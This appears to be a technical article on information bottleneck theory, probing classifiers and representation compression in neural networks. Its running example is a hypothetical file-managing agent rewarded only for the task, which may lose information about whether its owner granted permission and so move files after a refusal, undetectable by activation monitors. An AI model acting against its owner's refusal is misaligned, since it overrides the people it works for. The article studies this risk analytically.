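# Information bottleneck compression and the loss of task-irrelevant structure in learned representations

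## What a trained network may keep or lose about its input

Under the information bottleneck principle, which comes from information theory, a good summary of data contains whatever helps to predict some target and as little else as possible. Researchers have applied this principle to neural networks, which process an input in a sequence of layers. Each layer turns the input into a list of numbers, its activations, which in effect summarize the input. Here, the *representation*, T, is the activations of one chosen layer, treated as a random variable computed from the input, X. The *target*, Y, is whatever the training signal scores, such as the correct label of a picture or the action that earns a reward.

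If trained networks behave as the information bottleneck principle describes, they discard input distinctions that the target does not depend on. This is usually harmless. For example, information about lighting is of little use for naming animals. But people sometimes later want a network to make a distinction that training never rewarded, and safety may depend on it.

The running example is a software agent that manages files for an owner. Each input contains two independent bits, A and B, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Bit A indicates whether the task requires moving a file (A = 1) or leaving it in place (A = 0). Bit B records whether the owner has given permission to touch the file. The reward depends only on A, so Y = A. After training, the agent always picks the rewarded action. Do its activations still contain information about B?

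### Counting the bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x), the entropy in bits is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and the agent's input, which has four equally likely values, has 2 bits. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average. It is I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T), where H(X|T) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once T is known.

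If a layer copies both bits, T determines X completely, so I(X;T) = 2. If the layer copies only A, B is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 given T, so I(X;T) = 1 and I(T;B) = 0. Both layers give I(T;Y) = 1, the maximum possible, and both support perfect behaviour. The information bottleneck objective ranks the layer that copies only A higher because it penalizes every bit of information about X.

You can't tell from the total which feature was lost. A layer that computes only whether A and B differ (their "exclusive or", A⊕B) also carries 1 bit about X, but no information about either A or B individually.

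If a later stage computes Z from T alone, it cannot recover information about B that T has lost. This is the data processing inequality, I(B;Z) ≤ I(B;T). It holds because Z adds nothing about B once T is known, so T and Z together carry exactly I(B;T), and they must carry at least as much information about B as Z does by itself. For the layer that copies A, I(B;T) is zero, so no later layer can predict permission better than chance, and neither can a monitor (a program that inspects activations for signs of trouble) that reads only that layer. The limit does not apply to a monitor with access to the input or an earlier layer, or to a later layer with a connection that bypasses T.

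### Four ways for a distinction to go unrewarded

In the example, permission is an *unrelated* distinction, meaning that it varies in the training data but is statistically independent of the target. Small changes to the training data give three other cases.

Permission is a *weakly relevant* distinction if an auditor inspects 2% of the episodes in which the owner has refused and rewards the agent for leaving the file alone in those episodes, whatever A is. Permission then slightly improves prediction of the target once the main feature is known. Permission is a *redundant* distinction if the owner grants it in exactly those episodes where moving the file is the right action. Then B = A throughout training, so no reward can distinguish an agent that follows the task from one that follows the owner. Permission is an *absent* distinction if the owner always grants it, because it then never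 varies in the training data.

The table gives the bits for each case. I(B;Y|A) is what B adds about the target for someone who already knows A.

| Permission in training | H(B) | I(B;Y) | I(B;Y\|A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated: independent of the target | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weakly relevant: 2% of refusals audited | 1 | 0.00007 | 0.005 |
| Redundant: B = A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Absent: B always 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

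An answer for one row does not carry over to the others. The bottleneck principle most clearly favors dropping B in the unrelated case. In the weakly relevant case, a network that estimates probabilities gains 0.005 bits by keeping B. A network that only has to choose the likelier action gains nothing, because following A remains the better choice in 98% of refusals.

In the redundant case, the measurement cannot show whether the network keeps anything about permission beyond what A provides. On training data, a representation that only copies A carries a full bit about permission. If owners instead refuse independently of the task, the same network with the same weights carries zero bits. Where permission is absent from the training data, there is no information about B to keep or lose, so the training distribution does not determine how the network will respond to its first refusal. That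 depends on the initial weights and on how the network generalises.

### Exact information and usable information

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models, any two different prompts produce different activations at the last position with probability one, both at initialisation and after any finite number of training steps. Taken literally, the definitions then imply that these activations lose no information about the prompt, which settles the question too easily.

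The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the weights. This function is smooth enough (real-analytic) that it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. A hand-built choice of weights gives the two prompts different activations, which rules out the first case, and gradient steps cannot map a region with volume into a set with none. In billions of comparisons on six language models, no two prompts had the same activations.

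By this result, I(X;T) = H(X), so the information about permission is always preserved. However, the theorem assumes smooth components and exact arithmetic, and it guarantees only that activations differ. The difference can be arbitrarily small. For example, a layer might have the single activation A + 0.001·B, which carries both bits in exact arithmetic. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added, A is still easy to recover, but the information about B falls to about 0.00002 bits.

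Difficulty of decoding matters as well as noise. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in cipher: they have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, and are worthless to a reader who cannot break the code. Their remedy is to fix a family V of permitted decoders. Write H_V(B|T) for the lowest average log loss that any decoder in V achieves when it predicts B from T, and H_V(B) for the lowest it achieves without T. The usable information, or V-information, is

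I_V(T→B) = H_V(B) − H_V(B|T).

If V contains every possible decoder, this is ordinary mutual information. Linear decoders are the usual restriction.

In the permission example, mutual information and usable information differ by a full bit. Suppose a layer has two activations, A and A⊕B. Together they determine B, so the layer's mutual information with B is 1 bit. But the best linear decoder with a logistic output can only answer "50%" every time, so the usable information for that family of decoders is zero. If a further layer compares the two activations, it produces B, and the same family can then extract the full bit. As Xu and colleagues stress, computation can therefore increase usable information, which does not obey the data processing inequality. A feature that seems lost at one layer by this measure may still be usable at the next.

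### Probes and what to compare them with

In practice, researchers measure usable information with a small classifier called a probe. They freeze the trained network, record its activations on examples with known values of the feature, train the probe to predict the feature from those activations, and test it on new examples. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks how to interpret a probe score of 87.8. The score means little without a baseline. One baseline is to always guess the most common value, but this is too lenient for questions about training.

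A better comparison is the untrained baseline, the same measurement on a randomly initialised copy of the network. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, probed untrained image networks for the colour, shape and texture of drawn objects. Their probes could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image classifier. In pictures of large letters built out of small ones, probes on that layer identified the large letter and the small letter each more than 60% of the time, against a chance rate of 4.3%. Because random weights scramble an image without destroying much of its information, finding a feature in a trained network is weak evidence that training put it there.

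*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) generalises the complaint. The title refers to a neuroscience study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in the brain scan of a dead salmon. In the paper's equivalent example, a simple probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews with some success from the activations of BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, even though the model's weights were entirely random. The paper proposes testing every finding against randomised versions of the network, and reports that for probes this removes some false discoveries and shrinks many of the remaining effects.

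Even with the baseline in place, a powerful probe may learn the feature itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using part-of-speech tags and ELMo, a language model that produces activations for each word of a sentence. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag.

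A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The gap between real and random, called selectivity, was 4.5 points for the larger probe and 26 for the linear one, though their accuracy on the real tags was almost the same. Cutting the larger probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by a tenth of a point. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still gives selectivity as the check on whether a probe's success reflects the representation. The measure best suits properties of single words. Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend it to whole sentences, and permission will often be a property of a whole situation.

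Weak probes err in the other direction. A linear probe on the activations A and A⊕B would fail to recover permission, even though the layer determines it completely. Belinkov cites an argument that researchers should use the most complex probe available because only such a probe estimates all the information present. This argument is sound if the question is about mutual information. But Hewitt and Liang point out that if a representation loses nothing, a strong enough probe with enough data can learn any task. The probe's success then reveals little about what the network made accessible. Using I_V avoids this dispute only because the investigator must specify the decoder.

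### Represented and used

A feature is *represented* if a probe can decode it from the network's activations, and *used* if changing it changes the network's output. For example, an agent might represent in every layer whether it has permission to move a file, but still move the file after a refusal because it doesn't use that feature.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a network can readily represent information its task does not need. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in the past tense, so tense never varied in training. A probe predicted tense from one encoder's activations with 82.8% accuracy (chance was 50%), compared with 82.9% for an encoder trained on an equally large set that mixed the tenses.

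Most of this came from word vectors pretrained on other text. With randomly initialized word vectors, the figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. The sorting rule also separated tenses imperfectly, agreeing with the benchmark's own tense labels only 89% of the time. Still, the two figures in each pair are nearly equal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a probe's score shows what a task required.

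Finding out whether a network uses a feature requires an intervention. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes to predict a feature from BERT's final activations, deleted the directions those probes relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe beat always guessing the most common answer. They then measured how accurately BERT still predicted words. A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common answer, yet deleting that information barely changed word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Deleting coarse part-of-speech information cut it from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%, so most of the drop came from losing the part-of-speech information. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation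 with the property's importance for word prediction.

The method can miss information that a network uses or could use. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers but no longer used them by the last. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a deletion can leave behaviour unchanged because a second pathway performs the same function. Elazar and colleagues also hold that a network cannot use information that a probe reads only at chance. This is true when the rest of the network is no more powerful than the probe, but not in the A and A⊕B layer, where one more nonlinear layer could use permission even though no linear probe had detected it.

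### No charge for extra bits

A standard training loss such as cross-entropy does not determine whether a network compresses its input, because it depends only on the network's outputs and the target and contains no term for I(X;T). An agent that copies both bits, A and B, but ignores B gets the same loss as one that copies only A. If trained networks do drop irrelevant detail, the cause must be the architecture, the optimiser or the limited size of a layer. Layer size appears to matter. In an artificial string-matching task, Ravichander and colleagues found that less information about an irrelevant letter could be read from narrower encoders, although they performed the task equally well.

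An open question, in Hermann and Lampinen's words, is whether irrelevant information is "suppressed, or just ignored". Comparisons with untrained networks give mixed answers. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how much of the variance in each layer's input a linear decoder could reconstruct from that layer's output. Averaged over layers, trained weights allowed less reconstruction than random weights in 10 of 13 image networks. The differences (trained minus random) ranged from −0.103 to +0.039, on a scale where 1 is perfect reconstruction. Three of the ten decreases were smaller than 0.01, which the researchers treat as within the sensitivity of their decoder.

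Whether trained filters keep more of their input than random filters can depend on the measure. In a simplified model of one network's layers that allowed exact calculation, Spiridonov and colleagues found two layers whose trained filters carried less mutual information about their input than random filters did, but at low noise let a linear decoder reconstruct more of it.

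## Theory of what the information bottleneck discards

Unlike standard training losses, the information bottleneck objective penalizes every bit of information that a representation keeps about the input. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) introduced it in *The information bottleneck method* to fill a gap in rate distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression. Rate distortion theory seeks the shortest description of a signal that keeps the average error below some limit. Using it requires a distortion function, which specifies how bad each possible error is, and for most signals nobody knows the right one. For example, a transcript of a speech takes far fewer bits than the recording and preserves every word, but loses the sound of the speaker's voice. Whether that loss counts as an error depends on what the listener wants.

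Tishby and colleagues let a second variable, the target Y, settle the question. If Y is the transcript, the voice is irrelevant. If Y is the speaker's identity, it is essential. Given the joint distribution of X and Y, the problem is to choose an encoder p(t|x), meaning the probability of each value t of the representation for each input x, that minimises

L = I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y).

β sets how many bits about the input one bit about the target is worth. At β = 0 the best representation is a constant, and as β grows it becomes more detailed. Here β always multiplies the prediction term, but many later papers attach it to I(X;T) instead, so that a large β means strong compression. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, trace the problem back to a 1975 paper by Witsenhausen and Wyner, who needed it for a different purpose.

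### How the algorithm finds an encoder

Setting the derivative of L with respect to p(t|x) to zero, while keeping the probabilities normalised, gives three equations:

p(t|x) = p(t)·exp(−β·D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]) / Z(x,β)

p(t) = Σₓ p(x)·p(t|x)

p(y|t) = Σₓ p(y|x)·p(t|x)·p(x) / p(t)

Z(x,β) makes the probabilities for each x sum to one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D[p‖q] = Σ p·log(p/q), which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. It compares the best prediction of Y from the input x with the best prediction from the codeword t. An input is therefore likely to be assigned to codewords that are common and that give nearly the same prediction of Y as the input does. This divergence acts as the distortion function, which is derived here rather than assumed as in rate distortion theory.

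The input x appears on the right side of the encoder equation only through p(y|x), so two inputs with the same p(y|x) get the same encoding. The encoding therefore discards any distinction between inputs that does not affect the prediction of the target.

Each equation depends on the others, so Tishby and colleagues solve them iteratively. They start from any encoder, compute p(t) and p(y|t) from it, use those to compute a new encoder, and repeat. Every step lowers the same bounded quantity or leaves it unchanged, so the procedure converges. But that quantity is not jointly convex in all three distributions, so different starting points may lead to different solutions.

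The table gives the probability of the first codeword for each input when the procedure is applied to the permission example with Y = A, two codewords and β = 2. The initial encoder mixes information about both bits.

| Input | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, B = 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| A = 1, B = 0 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
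| A = 0, B = 0 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

A single round removes all information about B. The later rounds only sharpen the copy of A.

The minimal sufficient statistic links the information bottleneck to classical statistics. A representation T is sufficient if it keeps all the information X has about Y, so that I(T;Y) = I(X;Y), and minimal if no sufficient representation carries less information about X. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe the information bottleneck as a relaxation of this idea that lets T be random and lose some predictive power in return for compression. The relaxation is useful because, outside a special class of distributions called the exponential families, the size of exact sufficient statistics grows with the sample size.

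With finitely many inputs, the minimal sufficient representation groups the inputs that have equal p(y|x). In the weakly relevant case, an auditor checks 2% of refusals. When the task requires a move, moving earns the reward with probability 1 with permission and 0.98 without it; when the task requires no move, the probability is 0 either way. The inputs therefore form three groups, which carry 1.5 bits, and the representation records permission only for tasks that require a move.

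### Solving the permission example

When Y = A, a constant representation gives L = 0, a copy of A gives 1 − β, and a copy of both bits gives 2 − β. The constant has the lowest L when β < 1, and the copy of A has the lowest when β > 1. For any β, copying both bits gives an L that is 1 higher than copying only A.

Comparing three candidates does not rule out some cleverer representation, but the chain rule for mutual information does. It splits the cost into I(X;T) = I(A;T) + I(B;T|A), and since Y = A,

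L = (1 − β)·I(A;T) + I(B;T|A).

The last term is never negative and β does not appear in it, so it is zero for every optimal representation. Because A and B are independent, I(B;T) cannot exceed I(B;T|A), so it is also zero, and T contains no information about permission at any β.

Permission becomes weakly relevant if Y equals A with probability 0.95 when the owner has refused (B = 0) and with probability 0.85 when the owner has agreed (B = 1). Y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases, so B alone provides no information about Y, but it does affect how reliably A predicts Y. A copy of A carries 0.531 bits about Y, and a copy of both bits carries 0.552. Including B adds 1 bit to the representation but only about 0.021 bits of information about Y, so a full copy of B improves the bottleneck objective only above β ≈ 48.

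A noisy copy of B becomes worth including at a lower β than an exact copy. Suppose T contains A together with a version of B that is wrong with probability ½ − δ. For small δ, this copy adds about 2.9·δ² bits of information about the input and about 0.080·δ² bits about the target, so the threshold for β is their ratio, about 36. Asymmetric noise, such as a rarely used codeword that hints at a refusal, lowers the threshold to about 34.7. As β rises, the error rate of the best symmetric copy falls from 20% at β = 40 to 9% at β = 48 and 0.25% at β = 100. There is therefore a range of β in which the optimal representation contains permission, but too noisily for anyone to rely on it.

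Permission never changes which action is more likely to earn the reward, so the objective retains B at high β only because it scores predicted probabilities.

In the audited version, permission adds even less relevant information, 0.005 bits. Keeping a full copy of B improves the objective only when β is above about 199. A copy that records permission only for tasks requiring a move uses half as many bits and improves the objective when β is above about 99.

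For Gaussian variables the thresholds have an exact formula, which Goldfeld and Polyanskiy reproduce. The best representation is a set of linear projections of X plus noise. Each projection enters the representation at β = 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the share of its variance that Y does not explain. A projection enters at β = 2 if Y explains half of its variance and at β = 100 if Y explains 1%. It never enters if Y explains none of its variance.

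The optimum is not unique when a distinction is redundant. When B = A throughout training, the input takes only two values, and a copy of A, a copy of B and a copy of both all score 1 − β. These representations differ only when the owner refuses a move that the task requires or permits one that the task does not require, which never happens in training. A few disagreements between A and B would break the tie. If B differed from A in 1% of episodes and the reward followed A, a copy of A would still score 1 − β, but a copy of both would keep 0.08 more bits about the input, and a copy of B would carry 0.08 fewer bits about A.

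When a distinction is absent from the training distribution, the objective does not constrain its encoding. Every sum in L weights inputs by their probability, and refusals have probability zero, so their encoding does not affect L. The encoder equation does not determine their encoding either, because the training distribution does not define p(y|x) for an input that never occurs.

### A limit on information about nuisances

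Real inputs contain far more than two bits, and nobody can list every distinction in them. A more general result limits what a representation can contain about any of them. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define a nuisance as a variable n that affects the input but is independent of the target, I(Y;n) = 0. They prove that if T is sufficient, then

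I(T;n) ≤ I(X;T) − I(X;Y).

T depends on Y and n only through X, so the data processing inequality gives I(T;Y,n) ≤ I(X;T). The chain rule splits the left side into I(T;n) + I(T;Y|n). Because Y and n are independent, I(T;Y|n) is at least I(T;Y), which equals I(X;Y) because T is sufficient for Y. Substituting and rearranging gives the bound I(T;n) ≤ I(X;T) − I(X;Y).

With Y = A, a representation that copies only A has a bound of 1 − 1 = 0 bits on its information about any nuisance, so it contains none. A representation that copies both bits has a bound of 1 bit, which equals its information about B. Achille and Soatto also show that, for any input distribution with a discrete target, one can construct a nuisance about which the representation's information is within H(Y|X) of the bound. When the input determines the target, H(Y|X) is zero, so all the information beyond what the target requires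 is about some nuisance. A sufficient representation is then invariant to nuisances exactly when it is minimal.

The result limits the total nuisance information in a representation but does not identify which nuisance the excess concerns. One excess bit in a representation of a photograph might be about the lighting or about something that matters for safety. The result also holds only for sufficient representations. When Y = A, for example, a representation that copies only B has I(X;T) − I(X;Y) = 0 but contains a full bit about the nuisance B.

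The definition of a nuisance can also include variables that help predict the target. In the example with probabilities 0.95 and 0.85, permission is independent of Y and so counts as a nuisance. But the four inputs give four different probabilities for Y, and a sufficient representation must distinguish all four. Even the minimal one therefore contains a full bit about permission. This is consistent with the theorem, because the bound in this example is 2 − 0.552 = 1.448 bits, but "invariant" can then only mean as insensitive as a sufficient representation can be. The theorem does not apply to a redundant permission bit, because that bit is not independent of the target.

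### Versions that a network can train on

The iterative algorithm needs the full joint distribution of X and Y, which is unknown for photographs or text. In ordinary networks without noise, I(X;T) is typically either fixed at H(X), as in the language models that Nikolaou and colleagues studied, or infinite if the inputs are continuous, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain, so training cannot reduce it.

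*Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) dealt with both problems by adding noise to the representation and replacing each mutual information term with a bound that a network can compute. An encoder network maps each input to a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every activation, and the representation is T = μ(x) + σ(x)·η, where η is standard normal noise. The randomness enters only through η, so gradients can pass through μ and σ as usual.

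A decoder network q(y|t) then predicts the target from T. No decoder can achieve a lower average log loss than the true distribution p(y|t), so H(Y) minus the decoder's loss is a lower bound on I(T;Y). Since H(Y) is fixed, ordinary cross-entropy training raises this bound.

The compression term equals the average of D[p(t|x) ‖ p(t)]. Computing p(t) would require averaging the encoder over every possible input, so Alemi and colleagues substitute a fixed distribution r(t), a standard normal. The substitution can only increase the term, by D[p(t) ‖ r(t)], and so gives an upper bound on I(X;T). With β on the prediction term, as in *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023), the loss for a training example (xᵢ, yᵢ), averaged over the noise, is

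D[p(t|xᵢ) ‖ r(t)] − β·log q(yᵢ|t).

Unlike plain cross-entropy, this loss directly rewards a network for erasing permission. An activation with mean μ and standard deviation σ incurs a penalty of ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. The penalty is zero only if μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input, which makes the activation pure noise. If an activation encodes B and the decoder doesn't use it, gradient descent lowers the loss by pushing the activation towards pure noise.

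The bound can also considerably overstate how much information an activation carries. Suppose an activation encodes permission with means of ±0.995 and a standard deviation of 0.1. It carries almost exactly 1 bit about B, but the loss penalizes it as if it carried about 3.3 bits. The thresholds from the exact theory therefore do not apply to the trainable version, which may discard a weakly relevant feature that the exact objective would keep.

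Alemi and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits, among other data. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy report that it classified digits more accurately than networks with standard forms of regularisation, and that it resisted adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause errors) better than competing methods. With a representation of two activations, stronger compression widened the noise around each image's encoding until the digit classes overlapped. Beyond a critical strength, the encoding collapsed and lost even the information about which digit was shown.

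The conditional entropy bottleneck takes a different starting point. *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020) defines the ideal representation by the "minimum necessary information", the point at which I(X;T), I(T;Y) and I(X;Y) are all equal. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) gives the corresponding objective as minimising

I(X;T|Y) − γ·I(T;Y).

The conditional term counts only the bits about the input that the target does not account for. Because T depends on Y only through X, I(X;T|Y) = I(X;T) − I(T;Y), and the objective is the original L with β = 1 + γ. When Y = A, copying A gives an objective value of −γ and copying both bits gives 1 − γ, so copying A is better for every positive γ. When the target is noisy, the ideal point may not exist. In the example with probabilities 0.95 and 0.85, I(X;Y) is 0.552 bits, but a sufficient representation needs 2 bits.

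To train this version, one writes the conditional term as H(T|Y) − H(T|X). The encoder gives H(T|X), and a learned distribution of representations for each label, b(t|y), gives an upper bound on H(T|Y). Because these distributions adapt during training and replace the single fixed distribution r(t), the conditional term does not penalize a representation for separating the labels. The conditional version compared favourably with the method of Alemi and colleagues in its author's experiments, and *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* suggests that this extra flexibility may be the reason.

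Achille and Soatto limited information elsewhere in the network, by adding noise to its weights. They trained a classifier on 40 attributes of celebrity faces, then trained a generator to reconstruct each face from the classifier's representation. Under stronger compression, the reconstructions still matched the original in hair colour, sex and expression, but the generator invented new backgrounds and hairstyles. The theory predicts this pattern for details that the labels do not require. The reconstructions are weaker evidence than a measurement of information, because a generator can also replace details that it failed to extract from the representation.

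### When the input determines the label

Classification usually has one correct label per input, which makes Y a function of X. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, showed that the objective behaves strangely in this case. When the target is noisy, the curve of the greatest possible I(T;Y) against I(X;T) typically bends gradually, and each β gives a different point on it. When the target is deterministic, the curve rises in a straight line with slope 1 until both quantities equal H(Y), and then it is flat.

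Varying β therefore does not trace out the trade-off curve, because every finite β above 1 selects the corner of the curve, where T is a copy of the label, and any β below 1 selects a constant T. Kolchinsky and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST and proposed squaring the compression term, which recovers the points in between.

The points on the rising line may not be worth recovering. A representation that contains the label with probability α and is otherwise blank lies on this line for every α, yet it compresses only by discarding information at random. The objective does not reward grouping similar classes, so a compressed representation of animal photographs need not put similar breeds of dog together. In one MNIST run, the squared objective sorted the ten digits into three clusters: the 1s, the 7s, and all the other digits. Other runs with the same settings grouped the digits differently.

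The layers of an accurate classifier also show no trade-off between prediction and compression. If a network makes no errors on its training data, every layer must contain all H(Y) bits of information about the label, because later layers cannot restore what an earlier one has lost. The layers can therefore differ only in how much other information they contain. All three results hold approximately when the target is almost deterministic.

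Because the curve has a sharp corner, the optimum can keep unrelated distinctions only when the objective does not penalize retained information. With any finite β above 1, the optimum discards everything except the label. Without the penalty, every representation on the flat part of the curve is equally good, from a copy of the label to a copy of the whole input. Kolchinsky and colleagues point out that ordinary cross-entropy training has no such penalty.

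The deterministic case is also more common than it looks. In most real datasets each input occurs only once, so the recorded label is a function of the input even if a noisy process produced it. If every episode in the noisy permission example came with a unique description, a representation could predict the training targets perfectly by memorising them. Permission originally contributed 0.021 bits by indicating how reliable A was, but it would add nothing to a representation that already contains every recorded target.

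### One task or many

Compression can nonetheless help a network generalise. In *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023) proved a bound on generalisation error, the gap between performance on training data and on new data. Their bound grows with the amount of unnecessary information in the hidden layers, whereas earlier bounds depended on quantities such as the number of parameters. In many of their experiments, networks with less unnecessary information also generalised better. They state that compression is one way to control the error but not a necessary one, so a network can generalise well while keeping much irrelevant detail.

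"Unnecessary" here means unnecessary for the training target. When Y = A, the bound improves if the network discards information about permission. The bound gives no guarantee to an owner who later wants the agent to obey refusals, because that is a different task.

*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separates the task, which determines what a representation must preserve, from constraints such as compression. Changing the task can reverse whether a representation may discard a given piece of structure. If the target is the input itself, as in a network trained to reconstruct its input, the bottleneck loss L becomes (1 − β)·I(X;T), and when β is above 1 the best representation keeps all the information in the input.

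*Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (2021) considers a family of tasks, an intermediate case between preserving information about one label and preserving the whole input. It studies the minimum number of bits needed to predict every target in the family as well as the original input would. The worst-case excess risk is the largest difference, across these targets, between the lowest log loss achievable from the representation T and the lowest achievable from the input X. Prediction is lossless for the whole family when this risk is zero.

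If the family contains only the question "does the task require moving the file?", 1 bit is enough. Adding "has the owner given permission?" raises the minimum to 2 bits, and a representation that keeps only the answer to the first question then has an excess risk of 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. This criterion does not depend on how often the second question comes up.

Training on a mixture of tasks is less strict, because frequency matters. Suppose a fraction f of the prediction term concerns permission and the rest concerns A. The objective is then

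I(X;T) − β·[(1 − f)·I(T;A) + f·I(T;B)],

and keeping B pays when β·f is greater than 1. At β = 200, questions about permission need to make up more than 0.5% of the total. The weakly relevant bit in the audited version had a similar threshold, but a direct question gives the network a reason to encode every refusal clearly, and not just those that come with a task requiring a move.

Because nobody can list every future task, *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* assumes an invariance, a set of changes to the input that don't change the answer to any task of interest. For recognising objects, small shifts of the image might qualify, and a compressor could then discard the object's exact position. The safety of this approach depends entirely on choosing the right invariance. For example, if a designer assumes that an owner's replies differ only in wording, the compressor may discard whether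 the owner refused.

### Whether gradient descent reaches the optimum

These results describe the best representation under an objective, but do not show that gradient descent finds it. Ordinary cross-entropy often has no unique optimum. For comparison, Kolchinsky and colleagues trained their MNIST network without a compression term. It predicted the digits almost perfectly, but its activations formed spread-out clusters that retained information about each image beyond its digit.

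Adding a compression term gives training a definite objective, but training may not reach it because the problem is not convex, the network can express only some encoders, and its decoder may be imperfect. Kolchinsky and colleagues still came close to the theoretical curve, but the representation collapsed to a constant once β fell below about 2.2, whereas in theory the collapse should occur at 1.

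Achille and Soatto argue that ordinary training implicitly penalizes information. In their account, the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on small random batches of data, limits how much the weights can store about the training set, and this in turn limits the information in the activations. They prove the connection for a single layer under specific conditions, including multiplicative noise on the weights and uncorrelated inputs. Measurements of whether ordinary networks compress as the account implies are in dispute. Even where the argument holds, the limit applies to total information, so a network may still keep more than the minimum. In the permission example, a limit of 1.5 bits on I(X;T) would leave room for a full copy of A and half a bit about B.

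## Mutual information measured in networks and the dispute over compression

If ordinary training compresses representations without a penalty term, I(X;T) should decrease at some point during training. *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) reported such a decrease. Other researchers repeated the experiment with small changes and saw no decrease. Much of the dispute since then has been about how to measure I(X;T).

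Both sides plot their results on the information plane, a graph with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. Each layer is a single point at any moment of training. In the permission example with Y = A, a constant layer sits at (0, 0), a copy of both bits at (2, 1), a copy of A alone at (1, 1) and a copy of B alone at (1, 0). Over training, each layer traces a path, moving up when it gains information about the target, which is called fitting, and left when its total information about the input falls. By the data processing inequality, a layer cannot lie above or to the right of the layer that feeds it.

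To draw the paths, researchers save the network at many points in training and pass a set of inputs through each saved copy. They sort the activations into a fixed number of bins, so that a layer's state becomes a list of bin numbers. They then count how often each list occurs. The input determines the state, so H(T|X) = 0 and I(X;T) equals the entropy H(T), which they compute from the counts. Counting separately for each label gives H(T|Y), so I(T;Y) = H(T) − H(T|Y).

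### Two phases of training

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby chose a task small enough to enumerate every input. Each input is a pattern of 12 bits, one for each of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, so there are 4,096 patterns and H(X) = 12 bits. Rotating the sphere doesn't change the yes-or-no label, so the label depends only on which of 64 groups of rotationally equivalent patterns the input belongs to. A layer therefore needs at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits, and it could drop whatever distinguishes the patterns within a group. The labels were slightly random, so the input carries about 0.99 bits of information about the label.

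The networks were fully connected, so every neuron received the output of every neuron in the previous layer, and the layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. Each hidden neuron applied tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, which the researchers divided into 30 equal bins. They trained 50 networks with different initial weights and training samples, using a cross-entropy loss with no term to encourage compression.

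During the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Over the thousands of epochs that followed, their information about the input, I(X;T), slowly fell. Information about the label mostly kept rising during this second phase in networks trained on 85% of the patterns, but networks trained on only 5% lost a significant part of it. So even in the original experiment, label information sometimes fell along with I(X;T), and Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attribute the overfitting in the small-sample case largely to compression.

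They also compared the trained layers with the theoretical optimum. For each layer, they used its predictions p(y|t) to compute the optimal encoder from the bottleneck equations, and searched for the β that brought this encoder closest to the layer's own. The layers were very near the theoretical curve, and deeper layers matched lower values of β.

They attributed the compression to noise in stochastic gradient descent. Early in training, the average gradient was much larger than its variation from batch to batch, so the weights moved steadily towards lower error. After about 350 epochs, the average had shrunk far below the variation. They argue that the weights then diffuse almost at random among settings that keep the training error low. This diffusion leads to the most spread-out distribution of weights that the error allows, which they claim maximises H(X|T). Since H(X) is fixed, I(X;T)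 must then fall.

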